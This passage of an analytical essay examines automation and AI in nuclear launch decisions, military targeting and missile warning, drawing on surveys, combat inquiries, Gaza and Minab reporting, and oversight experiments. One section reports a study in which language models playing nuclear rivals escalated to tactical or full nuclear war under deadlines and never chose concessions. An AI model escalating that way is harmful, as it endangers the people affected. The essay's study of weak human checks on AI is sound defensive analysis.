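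AI Frontiers makes a similar technical objection, that there is no data from nuclear wars to train on, and adds that an enemy could manipulate the system's inputs. Its main argument, a political one, is that leaders trust their own judgement too much to give up the most important decision of their lives, and that authoritarian rulers are even less willing to share power. Researchers reviewed more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military and found none about nuclear decisions. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (Shanahan, 2025) notes that Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in 2024 that AI must never replace human judgement in launching nuclear weapons.

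### Are automated threats more believable?

A leader might still want automation to frighten an opponent. It is hard to convincingly threaten a nuclear-armed country over a limited aim, because carrying out the threat would invite retaliation. The strategist Thomas Schelling compared such confrontations to the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who throws the steering wheel out of the car cannot swerve, which pressures the other to do so. Schwartz and Horowitz tested whether handing a launch decision to a computer has the same effect.

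A September 2023 survey asked 800 British citizens about an imagined Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030. Everyone first read that Vladimir Putin had warned NATO not to attack Russian forces there with missiles or strike aircraft, but had not mentioned nuclear use. They then read a version in which he explicitly threatened a nuclear response. Half were told that Putin would make the final decision, and the other half that AI would launch a weapon automatically if Russian sensors detected a NATO attack.

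When the threat was explicit, the share who thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon if NATO defied the warning rose from 35 to 56 per cent, and support for defying it fell from 54 to 45 per cent. People who read the automated version of the threat put the chance of nuclear use 12.3 percentage points higher than those who read the human-controlled version. They were also more likely to strongly oppose defying Putin (20 per cent, compared with 10.9 per cent).

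The first survey included a statement that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision. A second survey, of about 1,060 people in February 2024, omitted it because a real system might allow a human override. Respondents still found the automated threat more credible, but its effect on their willingness to defy Putin was no longer statistically significant.

In October 2024 the researchers put the second survey's wording to 117 members of the British Parliament. Each MP read both explicit threats, in random order.

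| Average answer from MPs | Ambiguous threat | Explicit, human-controlled | Explicit, automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that Russia uses a nuclear weapon if NATO defies it | 34.3% | 38.5% | 39.1% |
| Opposition to defying the threat, on a seven-point scale | 2.5 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| Chance that Russia uses a nuclear weapon by accident | Not reported | 26.3% | 28.2% |

MPs did not find the automated threat significantly more believable than the human-controlled one, but support for defying it was about nine percentage points lower, a difference of roughly ten MPs out of 117. The researchers suggest that MPs may have been less sure of their estimates when a computer was involved, or may have thought that an automated threat would make backing down easier to justify to voters.

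In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, published in August, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) called the changes "meaningful but modest". They found that credibility among the public rose by over 13 points, slightly more than in the first survey. They also discussed bluffing. Respondents had read that British and American intelligence had confirmed the system was on, but a real government would find this very hard to verify, and its opponent would have a reason to lie. The real effect could therefore be smaller. The researchers think even a reasonable chance that the system exists might make a government consider backing down.

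### Able to wait, or unable to stop

Automation helps a leader to wait only if the leader can cancel it, yet it makes a threat more believable because the leader may be unable to. Suppose an activated system receives a false signal with probability *e*, and a leader who wants to stop it succeeds with probability *c*. The chance of a mistaken launch is *e*(1 − *c*). If the opponent deliberately crosses the leader's red line and the leader would rather back down, the system still fires with probability 1 − *c*. Cutting *c* from 90 to 50 per cent makes both outcomes five times as likely.

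The public respondents seem to have recognized the risk of an accident. In the first survey, those who read about the automated system put the chance of an accidental nuclear launch over 13 points higher. That fear is useful to a government trying to intimidate NATO, but the government would also face the risk.

An opponent would find it hard to tell which purpose a system served. If Russia announced during a crisis that it had activated Perimeter, its leaders might be giving themselves time to check a warning, or they might be threatening to let a machine decide. Keeping the activation secret would avoid alarming NATO but lose the deterrent effect that Yarynich wanted. Schwartz and Horowitz recommend that nuclear states strengthen their ability to retaliate after a first strike. This would reduce the temptation to automate out of fear of decapitation, but would do less to discourage a government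 that wanted automation for blackmail.

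## Human approval under time pressure: combat records and experiments

Perimeter's duty officers would have had to approve a launch with almost nothing to check it against. People who approve targets proposed by other military systems can face a similar problem. A confirmation step works as a check only if the person refuses wrong proposals more often than right ones.

Suppose software proposes 1,000 targets and 100 of them are wrong. If the reviewer approves everything, the error rate among approved targets is 10 per cent. A reviewer who catches half the errors and refuses no valid targets cuts it to about 5 per cent. One who catches 90 errors but also refuses 45 valid targets cuts it to about 1 per cent. A reviewer who works from the same faulty record as the software may catch none of the errors, however long the review lasts.

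### Patriot crews in 2003

The US Army's Patriot system tracks aircraft and missiles by radar, classifies them and fires interceptors. On 23 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot crew in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning to base and killed both airmen. The system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and the crew thought it was heading towards them.

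The British Ministry of Defence's inquiry, published in 2004, found that the crew had about a minute to decide. They interrogated the aircraft's identification transponder and got no answer. Some of the battery's communications equipment had not yet arrived, so the crew lacked other units' wider picture of the airspace. The Army had trained them to react quickly and trust the system. The inquiry concluded that if they had held fire, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

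This is the clearest combat case for a short delay, because better information would have arrived within seconds. But the crew could not have known that, and waiting might have killed them if the object had been a real missile.

After the Tornado was lost, commanders told Patriot units to keep their launchers on standby so that the system could not fire by itself. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, writes in *Army of None* (2018) that a false ballistic missile track appeared on 2 April, and an officer ordered the launchers to "ready" in case they had to fire. The system was still set to engage ballistic missiles automatically, so it fired at once. The interceptors hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. Standby had worked as a confirmation step, but the officer who lifted it seems to have thought that the system would still need another confirmation before firing.

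In 2005 the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, noted that Patriot crews had faced nine Iraqi ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties. Even if the software had mistaken only one flight in 10,000 for a missile, crews would have seen about four false missiles alongside the nine real ones. The board thought Patriot's largely automatic operation suited a heavy missile attack, but it wanted operators to have more control in other conditions.

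More human control does not guarantee a better decision. In 1988 the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. The Navy's investigation found that the ship's computer had correctly recorded the airliner climbing, while crew members told the captain it was descending towards them. People under stress had misread the correct information or did not pass it on.

### Twenty seconds per target in Gaza

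In April 2024 Yuval Abraham reported in *+972 Magazine* that the Israeli army had used a system called Lavender to mark as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. He relied on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, who said the army had checked a sample of several hundred names, put the system's accuracy at about 90 per cent and then approved wide use of its lists.

Officers said they often spent about 20 seconds on a name before authorising a strike, mainly to confirm that the person was a man. The armed groups had hardly any women in their ranks, so a woman on the list was probably a mistake. This check could not catch a man whom the system had wrongly marked. Officers did not have to look at the raw intelligence or the reasons for the system's choice. One said he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval".

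The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants. It called the system a database for cross-referencing intelligence, described such systems as "merely tools for analysts", and said its directives required analysts to examine each target independently. Officers under pressure could have ignored such a directive. The 20-second figure comes only from the officers' accounts, because no public record shows how long the reviews took.

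If the figure is right, the army chose the pace. A Patriot crew had a minute because something was flying towards it, but most reviews in Gaza had no comparable time limit. At 20 seconds each, approving 37,000 names takes about 206 hours. At ten minutes each, it takes about 6,200 hours, or a month of ten-hour days for 20 officers. The officers told Abraham that their superiors kept demanding more targets, which would explain why nobody slowed down. Ten minutes would also have helped little unless officers had used the time to examine the underlying intelligence.

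### The school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war on Iran, a strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. It killed 156 people, 120 of them children, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026); other counts differ slightly. American forces were using Palantir's Maven Smart System. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes it as a decision-support program that combines data, identifies priority targets and helps choose weapons.

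The school stood less than 100 yards from an Iranian Revolutionary Guard naval base. It had been inside the base's perimeter until a wall separated it from the base sometime between 2013 and 2016, according to an Amnesty International analysis cited by Air Force Times. By 2026 the school had its own website.

The approvers apparently had much longer than a minute. For *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, Albergotti (2026) spoke to former military officials, who said the compound would have been on a target list that US Central Command had built over decades. Military lawyers scrutinise that list, and human reviewers would have looked at the target again 24 to 48 hours before the strike. If the reviewers had noticed something odd, they could have asked for software to compare old and new satellite images. Without that comparison, they would have had little reason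 to doubt that the whole site was military. The officials described the usual procedure, and Albergotti could not establish whether anyone had asked for a comparison.

Later leaks explained why the record was wrong. According to 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese summary of US press reports, commercial satellite images from 2018 showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch. An American intelligence analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but entered them in a system not connected to the main military intelligence database. Some Central Command staff had expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent information. Palantir's spokesperson said the company was not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting flaws in the intelligence. The company also says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*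 (2026).

If both statements are accurate, the staff relied on a software check for outdated records that did not exist. An officer who believes that software has already checked for outdated records has less reason to look for them, so this belief may have made human review less thorough.

The press accounts disagree about the role of AI. Albergotti's sources blamed the people who compiled the target list, and said the military mostly used AI to find unknown or moving targets. Bloomberg later reported that Maven had recommended the site, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Both accounts could be true, since Maven may have recommended a site that people had recorded as military years earlier. David Petraeus, a retired general, believes a human made the final call, but he had no official finding to cite. Even if he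 is right, that person may have seen only the outdated record.

Chennamkulath's *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (2026) summarises Bloomberg's account of the Pentagon inquiry, which lists compressed timelines, outdated intelligence and heavy reliance on AI among the causes. American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Nobody has published the number of reviewers, but if 20 people had worked 12 hours a day for two days, they would have had nearly half an hour for each of 1,000 targets. That is long enough to search online for a school, if someone is assigned to do it. According to Shrivastav's *Minab School Strike*, Bloomberg also reported deep cuts to the teams that protect civilians.

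Few official findings are public. In March, officials told reporters that a preliminary Pentagon inquiry pointed to an American strike based on outdated target data (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Investigators interviewed service members, but The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* relayed a CNN report in July that the military had delayed a related intelligence review. A United Nations inquiry published its conclusion that the strike may have been a war crime. As of 26 November, the Pentagon had still not released its findings, so the claims about over-reliance on AI come from officials who spoke to journalists about its inquiry.

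An extra day's wait alone would probably not have saved the school. The military had had about seven years since the analyst's note, and the step it missed was querying a second database or comparing two images.

Minab is one case, and accounts of disasters tend to focus on what failed. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, examined the early use of AI in American strikes in Somalia. It found more civilian harm after the military introduced AI, and no evidence that the software had reduced that harm. The timing does not prove that AI caused the increase, but the findings do not support the hope that faster analysis leaves officers more time to protect civilians.

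### Making people think before they agree

Combat cases cannot show what the same people would have done under a different procedure. Experiments can, though with lower stakes.

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn (2024) studied automation bias, or over-reliance on a machine's output, among 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants judged whether aircraft were friendly or hostile, some alone and others with advice from a human analyst or an AI system. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among the most knowledgeable. Brief training might therefore move officers from too much suspicion to too much trust. The participants were members of the public, so the result may not hold for trained crews.

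Zana Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested "cognitive forcing", or designing a screen so that people have to think before they accept advice. In their experiment, 199 people chose ingredient swaps to lower the carbohydrates in a meal, with help from a simulated AI. In one version they decided before seeing the advice, in a second they had to wait for it, and in a third they saw it only if they asked. People in these groups accepted fewer wrong suggestions than people who saw the advice and an explanation straight away, but they still accepted some. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped most. The benefit was larger for people who enjoy hard thinking.

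A military user who dislikes such a screen may ask for its removal or find a way around it. The main comparison also pooled the three versions, so it is weak evidence for the effect of waiting alone. Joon Sung Park and colleagues give more direct support in their 2019 paper, *A Slow Algorithm Improves Users' Assessments of the Algorithm's Accuracy*.

These designs put the delay before the advice, while the person can still form an independent view. Someone who has already seen the software's answer may spend the same 30 seconds looking for reasons to agree with it. A delay between the recommendation and the "approve" button is easier to add to an existing system, but it has less support from these studies.

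Human review can also make decisions worse. Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone. The losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks. When the AI is more accurate than the reviewer, the reviewer will sometimes overrule correct answers, so reviewers have to catch enough errors to make up for the ones they add.

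All of these experiments predate the current generation of AI. Some used simulated advisers, whereas a present-day model can generate a fluent justification for a wrong answer. More recent work studies the reviewer's job rather than the screen. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked four groups of three specialists to check an AI system's grading of students' tests. Each person had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or about 15 seconds each, slightly less than the reported time in Gaza.

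Many participants tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to look for the kinds of answer the AI tended to misjudge, or to focus on borderline cases. They also wanted a clearly defined role and the ability to consult colleagues. The study collected opinions and did not measure how many errors each approach caught, so it is more useful for deciding what experiments should test next. It does suggest that reviewers with 15 seconds per item might do better to skip most items and examine a few properly. Skipping items is tolerable in grading, where an error can be corrected later, but hard to defend when every item is a strike.

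Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) argue in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that overseers can work at several levels. Someone can correct a single output in real time, while others watch for patterns over weeks and change the system or the organisation around it. Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by whether it reduces harm, a stricter test than whether a person gave approval. The outdated Minab record was a problem for the slower level of oversight. A team that regularly compared the target list with recent images would have had years to find the school, without delaying any strike.

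### Language models in a simulated nuclear crisis

The approver may also receive worse advice when time is short. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) tested how three large language models respond to a deadline. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear-armed rivals. Each pair of models played six games, and each model also played once against a copy of itself, making 21 games and 329 turns.

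On every turn, each model assessed the situation and predicted the opponent's move, then announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announced intention. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 options that ranged from complete surrender to strategic nuclear war. The options had values from −95 to 1,000, which the models could not see. Occasionally the simulation replaced a chosen action with a more aggressive one to represent an accident, and notified only the side that had made the move.

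Nine games were open-ended, with a maximum of 40 turns. The other 12 had a stated deadline.

| Model | Won–lost, open-ended | Won–lost, deadline | Games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons | Games in which it reached full nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6–0 | 2–4 | 86% | None |
| GPT-5.2 | 0–4 | 6–2 | 64% | 2, both after accidents |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1–3 | 3–5 | 79% | 1, by choice |

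GPT-5.2 won none of its open-ended games but 75 per cent of its games with deadlines, while Claude's win rate fell from 100 to 33 per cent. These figures exclude games that models played against themselves. GPT-5.2's typical peak on the escalation scale rose from 175, which is nuclear posturing, to 900, which is above the level for threatening a strategic nuclear attack. Claude's typical peak was about 850 in both kinds of game.

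In open-ended games, GPT-5.2 mostly held back, and its opponents came to ignore it. In one game with a deadline, it showed the same restraint for 18 turns, then chose a wide nuclear campaign near the deadline, which the accident rule turned into full nuclear war. Half of the deadline games ended within two turns of the deadline. In one of them, GPT-5.2 had written that "time pressure" might bias its assessments "toward worst-case interpretations".

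At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. After a nuclear move, the opponent backed down only a quarter of the time. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing.

These results come from very few games. GPT-5.2 won six of its 12 games against other models. If those wins had fallen at random among the 12 games, a split as lopsided as the real one would have turned up about 6 per cent of the time. The figure is the same for Claude's eight wins. The two results also overlap, because three of GPT-5.2's deadline wins were against Claude.

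The change in escalation is less likely to be due to chance. Against other models, GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in one of four open-ended games and in all eight games with deadlines. That split would occur by chance about once in 55 tries. But the games with deadlines also used particular scenarios, such as fear of a first strike or the collapse of a regime, which might have provoked nuclear use without a deadline. Payne acknowledges that the design cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario. A better test would run the same scenario many times with and without a deadline.

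The deadline in the games also differed from the time pressure on a Patriot crew. It set the turn on which the game would end, but the models were not told to think faster. For a losing side, it meant that restraint would soon make defeat certain. The games are therefore more relevant to a leader who thinks the chance to act is about to disappear than to one who lacks time to read the evidence, although a missile warning creates both problems.

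All three companies have since released stronger models, so the win rates are a poor guide to any system a government might use now. The results are still relevant to testing, because a model that seemed cautious in open-ended games became very aggressive in games with deadlines. A government that tested an AI adviser only without time pressure could be badly misled about the advice it would give in a crisis.

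Two earlier studies make it less likely that the escalation was specific to Payne's game. Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues (2024) had five older models run simulated countries and found that all five models tended to escalate, sometimes unpredictably. Max Lamparth and colleagues (2024) gave models and national security experts the same US–China crisis. According to Payne's summary, the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and behaved differently when the scenario was reworded.

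Reid Pauly (2018) studied records of American wargames from 1958 to 1972 and found that senior officials, unlike Payne's models, were reluctant to use nuclear weapons. In a more recent virtual-reality exercise by Sharon Weiner and Moritz Kütt, volunteers played a president with about 15 minutes to respond to a reported attack, and most chose to retaliate. The results might differ because of the players, the scenario or the time limit. Neither set of games compared short and long deadlines in the same crisis, so they cannot show whether a deadline would change people's decisions as sharply as it changed GPT-5.2's.

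### What makes a check real

Faas and colleagues cite four conditions for effective oversight, from earlier work by Sarah Sterz and others. The overseer must be able to intervene, know enough to recognise a problem, be in a fit state to act and be motivated to do the job properly. The cases above suggest how an organisation could meet these conditions and how time affects them.

As with the false missile warnings, extra time helps only when useful evidence is about to arrive or the approver can obtain it. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado needed only a few more seconds, because the aircraft's flight path was about to change. At Minab, reviewers needed a reason and a means to look outside the main database. Before adding a delay, a designer should be able to say what the approver will learn during it and from what source.

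The evidence must also be independent of the software, or the approver can only confirm that the software processed its inputs correctly. Stanislav Petrov could compare the satellites' report with his own knowledge of American strategy, but an officer who sees only a name and a score has no such knowledge to check them against.

The equipment, as well as the rules, must allow an officer to refuse. An officer who thinks "ready" means "prepare to fire" has no chance to refuse if the system treats it as permission to fire. If a strike goes ahead unless someone objects, a tired or distracted person approves it by doing nothing. Requiring consent would prevent this, but in air defence the same lapse could then let a real missile through.

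The last condition is that refusing must not cost the approver too much. Let *r* be the chance that a target is wrong, given what the approver can see. Let *A* be the penalty for approving a wrong target, *s* the chance that anyone finds out, and *R* the penalty for refusing a valid one. An approver who cares only about these penalties will refuse when

*r* × *s* × *A* > (1 − *r*) × *R*.

If *r* is 10 per cent and every mistake comes to light, the approver refuses only when *A* is more than nine times *R*. If only one mistake in 20 comes to light, *A* must be more than 180 times *R*. Most officers also care about the people they might kill, but the formula shows how incentives can affect their decisions. A commander who demands more targets raises *R*, which encourages approval, while investigating each strike raises *s*, which encourages refusal. Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon and State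 Department adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk lies in "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards".

If officers faced no penalty for refusing but approving a wrong target could end their careers, a cautious officer might refuse everything, leaving the unit unable to defend itself. An organisation can protect officers who refuse for a stated reason and still review whether their reasons were good.

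A military can also measure whether human approval catches errors. Airport security services insert false images of weapons into luggage X-rays to see whether screeners notice them. A military could similarly add schools and friendly aircraft to the list of proposed targets during exercises. If reviewers approved all of 50 planted errors, their true catch rate would almost certainly be below 6 per cent, and the approval step would be close to a formality. Repeating the exercise with 20 seconds, two minutes and ten minutes per target would show how much the extra time affected the catch rate.

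## AI in missile warning

Missile warning crews have only minutes to check what their screens show, and none has seen a real nuclear attack. Software already sorts much of the data before it reaches them. Newer proposals would use machine learning, in which a program finds patterns in examples instead of following rules people wrote.

### What is in use and what is planned

The United States already uses rule-based software to combine early-warning data from several command centres, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025), which summarises a workshop of 30 specialists. Austin Long, a nuclear policy specialist at MIT who once worked for the Pentagon's Joint Staff, calls the present system "semi-automated". He explains in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear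 Risks* (2026) that computers do much of the processing of infrared and radar data.

Machine learning for missile warning is at an earlier stage. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) reports that in 2024 Northrop Grumman was developing software for the US Space Force to reject false missile tracks. The software uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to estimate whether it is likely to be a missile. Agahi gives no later status for the project, so it is safest to treat it as in development.

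The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), which brings commercial technology into the US military, has a more ambitious plan called the *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*. It gave companies until 24 September 2026 to propose software that would combine live video, satellite images, radar feeds and classified intelligence reports into one picture of space and missile threats. The software must display data within five seconds of its arrival, and preferably within two. Its alerts must work whether an analyst approves each step, a person only supervises, or the process runs automatically. A command could therefore set up the same product with or without a confirmation step.

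*Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (Peck, 2026) links the project to missile defence, where crews must quickly decide how to use scarce interceptors. The Defense Innovation Unit's request did not mention nuclear command. Nuclear warning crews also have to combine satellite and radar data, so they might want the same software, but this is an inference.

US Strategic Command has described its aims only in general terms. General Anthony Cotton, then its head, told senators in March 2025 that the command would use AI "to enable and accelerate decision-making" while keeping it subordinate to humans. Retired Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who once ran the Pentagon's AI centre, quotes this testimony. GovCIO Media's *Stratcom Commander* reports that Cotton's successor, Admiral Richard Correll, said AI will not replace humans for key decisions and that the military must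 combine its space-based sensors with intelligence sources. He also said the country was "not where we need to be yet" in putting new technology to use.

Specialists disagree about how much AI is already used in nuclear systems. Shanahan wrote in September 2025 that there was no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its NC3. The workshop participants said it was already there. Part of the disagreement is over the definition of AI, because the participants included rule-based programs. But a background paper for the workshop says that US commands have used "narrow AI tools for years" on early-warning data, which is harder to reconcile with Shanahan's view.

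Scharre and Depp (2026) write in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* that nuclear uses of AI are "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. The workshop participants also thought much of the US nuclear command system was too old to run modern AI.

Other uses are still ideas. Agahi describes proposals to compare the heat of a suspected launch with that of known missiles, and to look for unusual readings that reveal a faulty sensor. Long suggests adding intelligence about an adversary's nuclear readiness and submarine patrols.

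Satellites and radars have recorded many test launches, so engineers can train and test a program to detect missiles. But they have no examples of a nuclear missile attack with which to train a program to recognize one. The four Soviet missiles launched from the Kuril Islands in March 1980 were real but not part of an attack, so even a perfect missile detector would have raised the alarm. As Agahi points out, telling a threat from a test also requires political and military context.

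### Who gets the saved minutes

Supporters of AI in missile warning expect it to give leaders more time. Paul Scharre and Michael Depp argued in War on the Rocks' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability* (2024) that well-designed AI could reduce nuclear risk by improving early warning and making retaliatory forces more resilient. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) says faster analysis could give leaders more time to decide and de-escalate, but also warns of false alarms.

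Long accepts that AI could cause a false alarm but thinks the risk is "likely modest" compared with the risk from the existing system. That is the right comparison, since a 46-cent chip caused a false alarm in the existing system in 1980, but he gives no error rates. Officers found the false numbers in 1980 easy to doubt because they followed no pattern an attack would produce. A program trained on hundreds of real launches might make mistakes that look much more like an attack.

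Critics expect AI to shorten decision time instead. Some participants in the 2025 workshop feared that rapid AI analysis would encourage leaders to decide more quickly and so speed up a conflict. Slovic and Lin (2026) warn in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* that current systems could accelerate escalation and overwhelm leaders with information.

A time budget shows how both sides could be right. In the earlier example of a 30-minute missile flight, about 13 minutes remain between the radar report and the last moment to order a launch. Suppose, for illustration, that officers spend four minutes assessing the data and four reaching and briefing the president, which leaves five for the decision. If software then cuts the assessment to one minute, it frees three minutes.

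| Who gets the three minutes | Assessment | Required wait | Reaching and briefing the president | President's decision | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody yet (no AI) | 4 | 0 | 4 | 5 | 13 |
| The president | 1 | 0 | 4 | 8 | 13 |
| A required wait | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 13 |
| An adversary whose missile arrives three minutes sooner | 1 | 0 | 4 | 5 | 10 |

If the adversary fields a faster missile, the president gains no decision time compared with today. The software would still be useful, because without it the president would have only two minutes to decide.

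The president can also lose the time saved by faster assessments when the missiles have not changed. If advisers get used to one-minute assessments and still press for an order five minutes after the briefing, the president decides three minutes earlier than necessary. The workshop participants worried about this kind of pressure. A command could check for it in exercises by recording how long the person playing the president takes to decide with and without the software.

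The case for speed is strongest when a submarine launches a missile from close to the coast. If the missile arrives in 15 minutes, the president must decide within about eight minutes of launch. If detection takes one minute, seven remain, which is too few for a four-minute assessment and a four-minute briefing. Shortening the assessment to one minute would give the president two minutes to decide, which matters mainly if the president wants to fire before the missile lands.

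Radar does not detect an intercontinental missile until about ten minutes into its 30-minute flight, and software cannot change that. AI could give the president more time to decide only by making commanders confident enough to act on satellite data alone, without waiting for radar to confirm the attack.

A government that thinks its weapons are safe can spend three minutes checking a warning, while one that fears losing them may use that time to fire sooner. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* argues that states confident in their ability to retaliate are less likely to adopt AI in ways that speed up escalation. AI could itself undermine that confidence. Shanahan warns that if a system could reliably find a country's submarines or mobile missiles, that country would have more reason to strike first.

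There may also be safer ways to gain time. The workshop participants noted that the US government had no agreed method for comparing AI with other measures, such as a change in doctrine. Scharre later took the opposing side in CSIS's *PONI Live Debate* on whether the United States should rely more on AI for NC3 decisions. Debaters may not hold the views they defend, but a person can support his 2024 case for better warning and more resilient forces without wanting AI to advise the president.

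Some specialists question whether a faster response is desirable. At a February 2026 roundtable of more than 60 people, one panelist said that responding slowly to a possible nuclear escalation can help calm it. The panelist argued that diplomats who communicate through human channels move more slowly and with more restraint than an accelerated process would allow. The Federation of American Scientists then recommended avoiding systems that "automatically compress deliberation in crises".

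This was one expert's judgement, not the result of a study. It is most convincing for the days or hours before any missile is launched, when governments are interpreting troop movements and alerts and can still ask each other what they mean. A 15-minute attack leaves hardly any time for diplomacy. If AI also shortens the earlier period, leaders may lose time they could have used.

### Waits, first readings and cancelled alarms

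A warning centre could require a minimum wait between a machine alert and the leaders' conference. The idea draws on January 1995, when a few more minutes of tracking showed that a Norwegian rocket was heading away from Russia. During a three-minute wait, an intercontinental missile would travel roughly 800 miles, so radar operators would learn a good deal about its path.

If the attack is real, the president loses three minutes to the wait. In the submarine example, that would use up all the time for the decision and part of the time for the briefing. The rule could limit this loss by ending the wait as soon as a separate sensor confirms the alert, and by letting bomber crews start their engines in the meantime. It should also apply only when new data will arrive before the wait ends, because a wait that ends before the missile comes into radar view delays the conference without adding any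 data.

The centre could also ask an officer to read the sensor data and record a judgement before the AI's assessment appears. The idea comes from the experiments in which people accepted fewer wrong suggestions when they had to think first. Commanders would then have a human opinion formed without the AI's help.

DIU wants to combine data that arrives in bursts of up to five gigabytes a minute, which is more than any officer could read, so this design needs a simpler display from one or two sensors. The design could also lead commanders to dismiss a correct AI alert, because an officer may record "no threat" when a real missile is faint or unfamiliar. The workshop participants warned that people lose skills when they rely on machines, so officers would need regular practice at reading the data unaided.

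Displaying uncertainty is closer to adoption, because DIU already asks for confidence scores, visible reasoning and a record of data sources. A confidence score is useful only if it is calibrated, so that about nine in ten alerts marked 90 per cent turn out to be real. In 1983, the Soviet system gave its highest confidence rating to a false alarm caused by sunlight on clouds. Engineers can check calibration against test launches if the score is the chance that an object is a missile, but not if it is the chance of an attack.

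Wording and colour affect the reader too. Jon Wolfsthal, then the director of the federation's global risk programme, compared a green box reading "missile fueling identified" with a flashing red one reading "missile launch preparation detected". Both could describe the same event. A display that looks calm or shows a middling score could also delay a decision during a real attack, because a leader might wait for certainty that might never come.

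A stricter rule would let AI cancel or downgrade an alarm but never raise one. It goes further than Sankaran's sceptical algorithm, described in War on the Rocks, which would only advise the leader. Existing software already does something similar by rejecting false missile tracks.

The earlier figures for a single sensor show what such a filter could do. In a billion calm periods, the sensor gives about a million false alarms, and it detects 990 of 1,000 attacks. Suppose the filter removes 99 per cent of the false alarms and wrongly removes 1 per cent of the real ones. About 10,000 false alarms and 980 real ones remain, so the chance that an alarm is real rises from 0.1 to 9 per cent. The number of missed attacks also rises, from 10 to about 20.

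In calm times the filter removes about 100,000 false alarms for every real one it wrongly removes. In the crisis example, where an attack is 1,000 times more likely, that figure falls to about 100. A command might therefore let the software cancel alarms in peacetime but only downgrade them in a crisis, so that crews would still see each alarm along with the reasons for doubting it. The rule would still give up one possible benefit of AI, because the software could not warn of an unfamiliar missile that the older system had missed.

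### Two alarms from the same data

Another way to check an AI assessment is to compare it with a second one based on separate data. One program might use only satellite data and the other only radar data, which applies the two-sensor rule to software. If leaders must wait for both programs to raise an alarm, the system misses about 20 attacks in 1,000 instead of 10, and a real warning takes longer to reach them. But an alarm from both is much stronger evidence of an attack than an alarm from one.

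That holds only if the programs make different mistakes. In a billion calm periods, the first program gives about a million false alarms. If the second repeats half of them, there are about 500,000 false double alarms. Both programs also sound the alarm in about 980 real attacks, so the chance that a double alarm is real is 980 in roughly 501,000, or about 0.2 per cent.

The second alarm raises the probability of a real attack only from 0.1 to 0.2 per cent. An operator who assumes that the programs are independent will infer about 50 per cent, which is 250 times too high.

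| Share of the first program's false alarms that the second repeats | Chance of a real attack in calm | Chance of a real attack in a crisis |
|---|---|---|
| None, apart from coincidence | 50% | 99.9% |
| One in 100 | 8% | 98.9% |
| One in ten | 1% | 91% |
| Half | 0.2% | 66% |

Wrongly treating the two alarms as independent matters most in a crisis. If they are independent, the probability of an attack exceeds the earlier threshold for firing of about 99 per cent. If the second program repeats even one in 100 of the first program's false alarms, the probability falls just below that threshold. If it repeats half of them, there is a one in three chance that no attack is under way, while the operator believes the chance is one in 1,000.

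The shared fault behind the false missile warnings of June 1980 was a chip. AI programs can share faults that are harder to see, so using separate suppliers and screens does not guarantee independent evidence. Two companies might train their models on the same archive of past launches, and both models could then mistake the same rare reflection for a rocket. The companies might also adapt the same underlying model, or use data cleaned by the same software.

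A command could measure how often the second program repeats the first one's mistakes by running both on thousands of recorded false tracks. If the second repeated none of 300 such mistakes, the true share would probably be below 1 per cent, though only for the kinds of false track in the recordings. DIU's demand for a record of each alert's origin would also help operators, though less, by showing when two alerts came from the same sensor.

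### Epistemic capture

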